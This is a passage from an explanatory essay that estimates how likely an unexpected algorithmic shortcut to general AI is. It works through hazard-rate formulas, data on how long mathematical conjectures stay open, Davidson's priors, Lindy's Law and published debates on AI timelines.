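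Reasoning models have already weakened rules based on compute thresholds. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model below a threshold can become as capable as one above it if it computes for longer when people use it. Regulators could count that compute too, but the rule would then depend on how each customer used the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker's objection that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

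*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends thresholds as one tool among many and suggests combining them with tests of what models can do. It also considers effective compute, which adjusts for algorithmic efficiency, a promising measure. This measure could work for steady improvements in known methods, but regulators can't adjust for the efficiency of a method they haven't heard of. Tests of ability would work for any method, as long as the developer came forward.

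A shortcut would be an even bigger problem for an international halt. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes an agreement under which states would ban training runs above a compute threshold and move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. If the compute needed for a dangerous model fell, states would have to lower the threshold and monitor smaller clusters. Barnett thinks this would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train such a model.

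Barnett's plan therefore also restricts research into more efficient methods. Limiting compute alone might not prevent a discovery, since *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that only very tight caps would dramatically slow algorithmic progress. Barnett notes that relatively few people can advance the frontier now, so inspectors could track and regularly interview them. This would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves. He considers new paradigms almost impossible to reverse, because governments can't make people forget a published algorithm the way they can confiscate chips.

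## How is a probability worked out from these records?

The chance of a shortcut depends on how often such ideas turn up and how much time the known route leaves for one to appear. Let h be the hazard rate for a shortcut, and suppose the known route is due to reach general AI in N years. The chance that nobody finds a shortcut in a given year is 1 − h, and the chance of N such years in a row is (1 − h)^N. Therefore

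chance that a shortcut comes first = 1 − (1 − h)^N

As long as the answer is small, it is close to h × N, so doubling either one roughly doubles the chance.

N counts the years up to the date the roadmap predicts, rather than the date its route actually works. If the route never worked, counting until it did would make N infinite, and a shortcut would be certain at any hazard rate above zero. The last few years before the predicted date shouldn't count, because an idea found then would come too late to develop.

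Roadmaps give different dates, and a small chance of a long wait can raise the estimate considerably. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance to a date 5 years away, 30% to 15 years and 20% to 50 years. At a hazard rate of 1% a year, the chance of a shortcut is 4.9% over 5 years, 14% over 15 years and 39% over 50 years. The weighted average is 14.5%, and more than half of it comes from the 50-year date, which the forecaster thought least likely. Using only the most likely date gives 4.9%. Using the average date, 17 years, gives 15.7%, which is slightly too high because each extra year adds less than the one before.

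The harder problem is finding h. Three kinds of record give very different answers.

### How long do mathematical conjectures last?

Mathematics has unusually good records of how long hard questions stay open. A conjecture is a statement proposed as true without a proof, and historians usually know when it was proposed and when it was settled. AI Impacts collected these dates in 2014 for conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, then updated the list in 2020 (Bergal, *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*).

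Many of the conjectures were still open. Leaving them out would make the typical wait look too short, since the slowest cases would be missing. AI Impacts therefore used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method for data in which some waits haven't ended. At each age, it compares the number of conjectures settled with the number that were still open. If 50 conjectures were open after 80 years and mathematicians settled one in the next year, the estimated share still open falls by 2%. An unsolved 60-year-old conjecture counts in every comparison up to age 60 and in none after that.

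The resulting curve closely fits an exponential with a half-life of 117 years. The hazard rate is therefore

1 − 0.5^(1/117) = 0.59% a year

An exponential curve also means that the rate doesn't change with age, so a conjecture that has been open for a century is as likely to be resolved next year as a new one. The race formula likewise assumes that the rate of finding shortcuts doesn't change over time.

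Bergal lists several biases, which don't all shift the estimate in the same direction. People may remember an old conjecture mainly because somebody solved it, which would make the true rate lower. They may also remember conjectures because they were especially hard, which would make the rate for ordinary problems higher. The oldest part of the curve is based on few cases. The list of conjectures also ends before AI systems began settling famous problems, so 0.59% is probably too low for mathematics now.

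Bergal suggests using the figure for AI only to the extent that open theoretical problems in AI resemble mathematical ones. The figure is also the rate for a single question. If five separate questions were open and answering any of them would lead to a shortcut, the rate would be about 2.9% a year. Nobody knows how many such questions there are, if any.

### Davidson's priors

Tom Davidson took a broader approach in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He imagined somebody who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and received only yearly updates on the field's resources and on whether general AI existed yet. He asked what chance of general AI this person should expect in later years. (His bar is slightly higher than the usual one here, because the AI must also cost no more than a human worker.)

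One simple method is Pierre-Simon Laplace's *rule of succession*, which treats each year as a try with the same unknown chance of success. It starts by assuming that this chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After n failures, the chance of success on the next try is 1/(n + 2). By 2020, 64 years had passed without general AI, so the rule gave a 1 in 66 chance for the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036.

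Davidson thought this was much too high. Before any failures, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% within ten years, which would have been unreasonable to believe in 1956. The answer also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long one try lasts. The ten-year chance is 83% if a try lasts two years and 99% if it lasts a month.

He fixed both problems by choosing the *first-trial probability*, the chance of success on the first try, from evidence about similar projects. If it is 1/X, then after n failures the chance on the next try is

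1 / (X + n/v)

Here v, which Davidson calls the number of virtual successes, sets how firmly a person holds the first guess. Suppose the first guess is 1 in 100 and research then fails for 50 years. With v at 10 the chance falls only to 1 in 105, and with v at 0.1 it falls to 1 in 600. Davidson thought both were unreasonable and mostly used v = 1, which gives 1 in 150.

He drew the first-trial probability from four reference classes:

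| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests, per year | Davidson's view of how informative it is |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; perhaps 1/300, at most about 1/50 | Most informative |
| Other transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly informative |
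| Inventions that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

The first row is based on a list of 11 successes with a median time to completion of 75 years, and Davidson lowered his estimate to allow for the failures missing from the list. The second row is a check on the method. If every ambitious technology got a high probability, the same reasoning would predict far more world-changing inventions each decade than anybody expects. The conjectures, which come from AI Impacts' study, had the best data, but Davidson doubted that settling a conjecture is much like building general AI.

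He settled on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central guess, and called all the arguments for it fairly weak. The central guess gave a 4% chance of general AI between 2020 and 2036. The 64 years of failure hardly affected this figure, because someone who expects a project to take centuries learns little from a few decades without success.

#### Years, researchers or compute

If each year counts as one try, a year with a hundred researchers counts as much as a year with a hundred thousand. Davidson therefore also defined a try as a 1% increase in the total years of work researchers have done, or as a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run.

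To set the first-trial probability for researchers, he assumed that his calendar-year estimate was right for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930. AI papers had been growing at about 11% a year, so he counted roughly two and a half times as many trials each year as in a typical field. The extra trials raised the chance of general AI by 2036, but they also meant more past failures, so the chance only doubled, from 4% to 8%.

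| What counts as a try | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more compute in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson combined these into a single estimate of 8%, with plausible values from 1% to 18%. The estimate fell slightly when he gave some weight to the possibility that general AI can't be built.

Some of his inputs are now out of date. He cautiously assumed that the largest training run in 2036 would cost $100 million, at computing prices a hundred times lower than in 2020. That would buy about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4 used about three-quarters as much in 2025. So most of the tries he cautiously expected by 2036 had already taken place by then.

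Carrying his central figures forward to the end of 2026 gives a yearly chance of general AI of about 0.27% if tries are years and 0.5% if they are researcher-years. If they are increases in compute, and compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the chance is about 1.4%. (The last figure leaves out an adjustment that Davidson made for starting the count later.)

These estimates are far too low for 2026 as forecasts of general AI, because the person in isolation knows nothing about what language models can do. That ignorance matters less when estimating the chance of a shortcut, since nobody knows how close an undiscovered method is. Of the three definitions, researcher-years probably suits shortcuts best, because more people can search in more directions. Compute suits them worst, since the amount used in the largest run mainly measures progress along the known route.

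### Lindy's Law

Alexander's estimate in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* uses only the time since the last big advance. If that was T years ago, the chance of another within t years is

t / (t + T)

The formula follows from assuming that today is a random moment in the gap between two advances. The share of the gap that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If T years have passed since the last advance, the next one arrives within t years if those T years make up at least T/(t + T) of the whole gap. The chance of that is 1 − T/(t + T), or t/(t + T).

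For an advance the size of the transformer, T is nine years, so the chance is 25% within three years and 36% within five. For one the size of deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, T is sixteen years, so the chance within five years is 24%. The result depends heavily on which advances count. Reasoning models appeared two years ago, so by the same rule an advance of that size has a 71% chance of arriving within five years.

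Alexander considers the objection that researchers find the easiest ideas first, which would make each gap between advances longer than the last. He answers that the number of researchers also grows, which usually keeps the gaps about equal. He adds that the field is now growing unusually fast, so he expects the next advance to come sooner than the rule predicts.

Davidson's criticism of Laplace's rule also applies to Lindy's Law, because the two are almost the same. After nine years without success, Laplace's rule gives a 33% chance of success within five years, and Lindy's Law gives 36%. In 2018, a year after the transformer, Lindy's Law gave a 50% chance of an equally important idea within twelve months, which nobody had good reason to believe. The problem is less serious after nine years, and advances of this size have happened before, unlike general AI.

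Counting advances avoids relying on a single gap. Alexander's list of landmarks has only two advances since the multi-layer perceptron of 1967 that are at least as big as the transformer, namely deep learning and the transformer itself. Two in 59 years gives a 3.4% chance of another each year, or 16% over five years. That is probably too low for the present, since far fewer people worked on AI for most of that time.

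### Why the answers differ so much

| Event | Chance in the next year | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody settles a given conjecture | 0.6% | 3% |
| General AI by any method (Davidson, calendar years) | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| General AI by any method (Davidson, researcher-years) | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| An advance the size of deep learning (Lindy) | 6% | 24% |
| An advance the size of the transformer (Lindy) | 10% | 36% |

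None of these events is a shortcut to general AI, so the gap between 3% and 36% does not reflect disagreement about how likely a shortcut is. A transformer-sized advance happens more often than a solution to a particular famous problem, partly because any idea of that size counts, whatever question it answers.

Each figure needs a different correction. A settled conjecture corresponds to answering one question, so a forecaster has to judge how many questions matter and how likely an answer is to produce general AI. Davidson's figures are already about general AI, but they include the chance of reaching it by the known route, so only part of that chance applies to unexpected methods. The Lindy figures need the largest correction, since even the transformer was at first equivalent to only a few years of progress.

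For every row, the forecaster then has to multiply by the chance that the new method is ready before the known route's date. The forecaster needs to take similar care with the rate of about 0.1% a year for large technological jumps (see "How often has a technology jumped far ahead of its trend?").

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are an illustration. They show how the parts fit together, and someone with different views should replace them.

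The calculation starts with the yearly rate of transformer-sized advances. The count since 1967 suggests about 3%, Lindy's Law gives 10% for the next year, and 6% lies between them.

The next step is to estimate the chance that such an advance is enough for general AI without another idea of the same size. There is almost no evidence about this. Two advances since 2010 were not enough, and Laplace's rule would give the next one a 25% chance. Since that rule tends to overestimate, 25% can serve as the top of the range, with 10% in the middle and 3% at the bottom. Multiplying this chance by the rate of such advances gives the hazard rate for a shortcut.

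The last step is to subtract three years from the time until the known route reaches general AI. Two of those years are for developing the idea, and the third is the lead it needs to count as a shortcut. The bottom row of the table assumes a 50% chance that the known route takes 5 years, a 30% chance that it takes 10 and a 20% chance that it takes 20.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-sized advances per year | 3% | 6% | 10% |
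| Chance that one is enough | 3% | 10% | 25% |
| Hazard rate for a shortcut | 0.09% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| Chance of a shortcut if the date is 5 years away | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| If it is 10 years away | 0.6% | 4.1% | 16% |
| If it is 20 years away | 1.5% | 9.7% | 35% |
| Weighted average | 0.6% | 3.8% | 14% |

The low column uses a low estimate for every rate and the high column uses a high one, so the true probability is more likely to lie between them than at either end. The chance that one advance is enough has the widest range and the least evidence behind it.

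The definition of a shortcut affects the estimate as much as the rates do. If general AI had to arrive ten years early, as AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity, the idea would have to appear at least twelve years before the known route's date. Only the 20-year case would leave time for that, and the middle estimate would fall from 3.8% to about 0.9%. AI that does research could raise the hazard rate, but it also brings that date closer ("Does AI that does research make a shortcut more likely?").

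### What have experts said about unknown methods?

In the 2012–13 survey that found experts divided over whole brain emulation, Müller and Bostrom also asked almost directly about methods nobody had thought of. They invited 549 people and got 170 responses, which they reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The invitees were participants in two sets of AI conferences, members of a Greek AI association and the hundred most cited AI researchers. The survey asked what might contribute most to machines that could do most human professions, and respondents could choose as many of the 17 listed answers as they liked.

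| Answer | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computing hardware | 37.3% |
| Large-scale datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods "currently completely unknown" | 32.5% |
| Methods known to at least one investigator but not listed | 23.7% |

About a third of them therefore expected an unknown method to be important, but that doesn't mean they gave it a one-in-three chance of arriving first. Someone who ticked both neural networks and unknown methods might have expected the two to work together. Müller and Bostrom described the list as an eclectic mix and attached little importance to the particular options. They found no relevant correlation between the methods people chose and the dates they predicted for machines of this kind, so people who expected an unknown method apparently didn't predict unusually early or late dates.

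Neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets are the main ingredients of today's language models, yet each got less than 40% in these answers. The transformer was completely unknown at the time, so the people who chose unknown methods were arguably right, although the transformer is a kind of neural network. Unknown methods add to a familiar approach much more often than they replace it.

Fewer forecasts give a probability for a very different method. Cotra's 5% weight on the lifetime anchor comes close, but it concerns how much compute is needed, and Cotra doesn't separately estimate when somebody would find the method. In the play-money market on whether the first general AI will be a transformer, "no" includes late successors to the transformer as well as shortcuts.

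### Does multiplying the steps give too low an answer?

Splitting a forecast into steps can make almost anything look unlikely. The best-known example in AI is by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, an entry in a contest that Open Philanthropy ran. They meant AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at or below the cost of human workers, and that companies have already deployed on a large scale. They listed ten things that had to happen by 2043 and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

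| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delay caused by AI doesn't derail it | 90% |
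| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%, in large part because there are ten steps. Even at 80% each, ten steps would give only 11%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a product of ten probabilities is almost bound to be low. They consider whether theirs might be unfair because it ignores parallel routes to the same goal, or because the probabilities don't properly take the earlier steps into account. They answer that their steps are general enough to cover any algorithm that runs on ordinary transistors, and that they did adjust the later steps. For instance, they assume that if this kind of AI were close, people would build chip factories and power stations much faster than they do now.

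Critics replied that success in one area can make up for a shortfall in another. For example, AI that learns more slowly than people could still do most research if developers ran enough copies at once. One critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers will be above average by requiring each number to be above average. That would give 1 in 32, but the real chance is 1 in 2.

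The objection is especially strong for shortcuts, because a much more efficient method would help with several steps at once. If somebody found the kind of brain-like algorithm that Byrnes describes, the AI would learn quickly, cost little to run and need few new chips. If those three steps became certain and the others stayed the same, the product would rise from 0.4% to almost 14%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did consider efficient algorithms. They gave an 80% chance that general AI would need computing power within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's, in either direction. But they put the brain at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOPS, so even a system needing 10,000 times less would be above Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15. Their estimate therefore gives very little probability to a method that Carlsmith's report would make quite plausible. And if AI became cheap enough to pass their third step, it would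 probably need fewer chips, so their 46% for the production step looks low.

If two routes to general AI are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is one minus the product of their chances of failing. If one has a 0.4% chance of success and the other 5%, the total is 1 − 0.996 × 0.95, or 5.4%. Even a careful estimate for one route can't set an upper limit on the total.

The worked example above is open to the same criticism, because it multiplies the rate of large advances by the chance that a single one is enough. This leaves out a shortcut made from several modest ideas. A full estimate would include that possibility separately.

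Requiring several ideas doesn't always lower the probability. Davidson tested a version of his model in which general AI required two independent achievements, and adjusted it to keep the same chance of success within the first hundred years. The chance of general AI by 2036 rose slightly, from 4.2% to 5.4%. It rose because success became less likely in the earliest years and so more likely in later ones, and because the model allowed for one of the achievements having already been made by 2020. The chance would be lower if both were known to be missing then.

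### Can any record tell us about ideas nobody has had?

A more basic objection is that counting past discoveries can't show how many ideas are still missing. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, who research the risks of advanced AI, debated this in 2025. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Benson-Tilsen argues that a strong mind probably needs several algorithmic ideas, and that a computer doesn't contain them by default any more than a pile of steel is a bridge. He sees no strong evidence that researchers already have most of these ideas, so he thinks forecasters should spread their probability over a long period.

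He also thinks that most researchers never have the kind of idea that is missing, though a genius might have several in a lifetime. In his view, giving people ten times as much spare time wouldn't produce ten times as many such ideas. He put the chance that the leading companies' current work would lead to general AI by 2030 at under 4%.

Demski questioned the reference class. Insights come in different sizes in different fields, and he said that a programmer can often make an algorithm 10 or 100 times faster just by working on it. AI research also gives quick feedback, because people can try an idea and see whether it works. He asked why recent progress in AI shouldn't be the reference class for future progress in AI. He added that the argument about steel would also have shown that a bridge was a long way off, even with engineers trying to build one.

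His own record of recent progress had two large changes in training: the move to chat training in late 2022 and the move to reasoning models in 2024. That is about one every two years. At that rate, he expected only one or two more before AI assistants began to speed up research substantially. For general AI to arrive before 2030, either those changes would have to be enough or scaling would have to succeed before the money for it ran out around 2028. He lowered his estimate of the chance of such powerful AI before 2030 from about 50% to about 30%.

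Demski is right that the choice of reference class needs a defence, but both of his examples improved language models. They are evidence about the known route, and little evidence of how often a very different method appears. The rare insights Benson-Tilsen discusses are closer to what a shortcut requires, though he has no count of them either.

Demski's change of mind affects the chance that a shortcut arrives first, even if the hazard rate stays the same. He expects progress to slow sharply after 2030 if general AI hasn't arrived by then, because spending on compute can't keep growing as it has. Suppose a forecaster gives the known route a 30% chance of taking 5 years and a 70% chance of taking 30. With the middle hazard rate from the worked example and the same three years subtracted, the chance of a shortcut is about 11%, compared with 1.2% for a forecaster who is sure the known route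 will take 5 years.

Benson-Tilsen's objection is a good reason to distrust a precise hazard rate, but it doesn't justify choosing a very low one. He says a 15% chance of general AI by 2030 wouldn't have struck him as so strange, though he would still have disagreed with it. Uncertainty about the rate can even raise the overall chance. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5% a year. Over ten years, the chance of a shortcut is 1% in the first case and 40% in the second, which averages to almost 21%. Using a single rate halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, 0.7%, would give only 7%.
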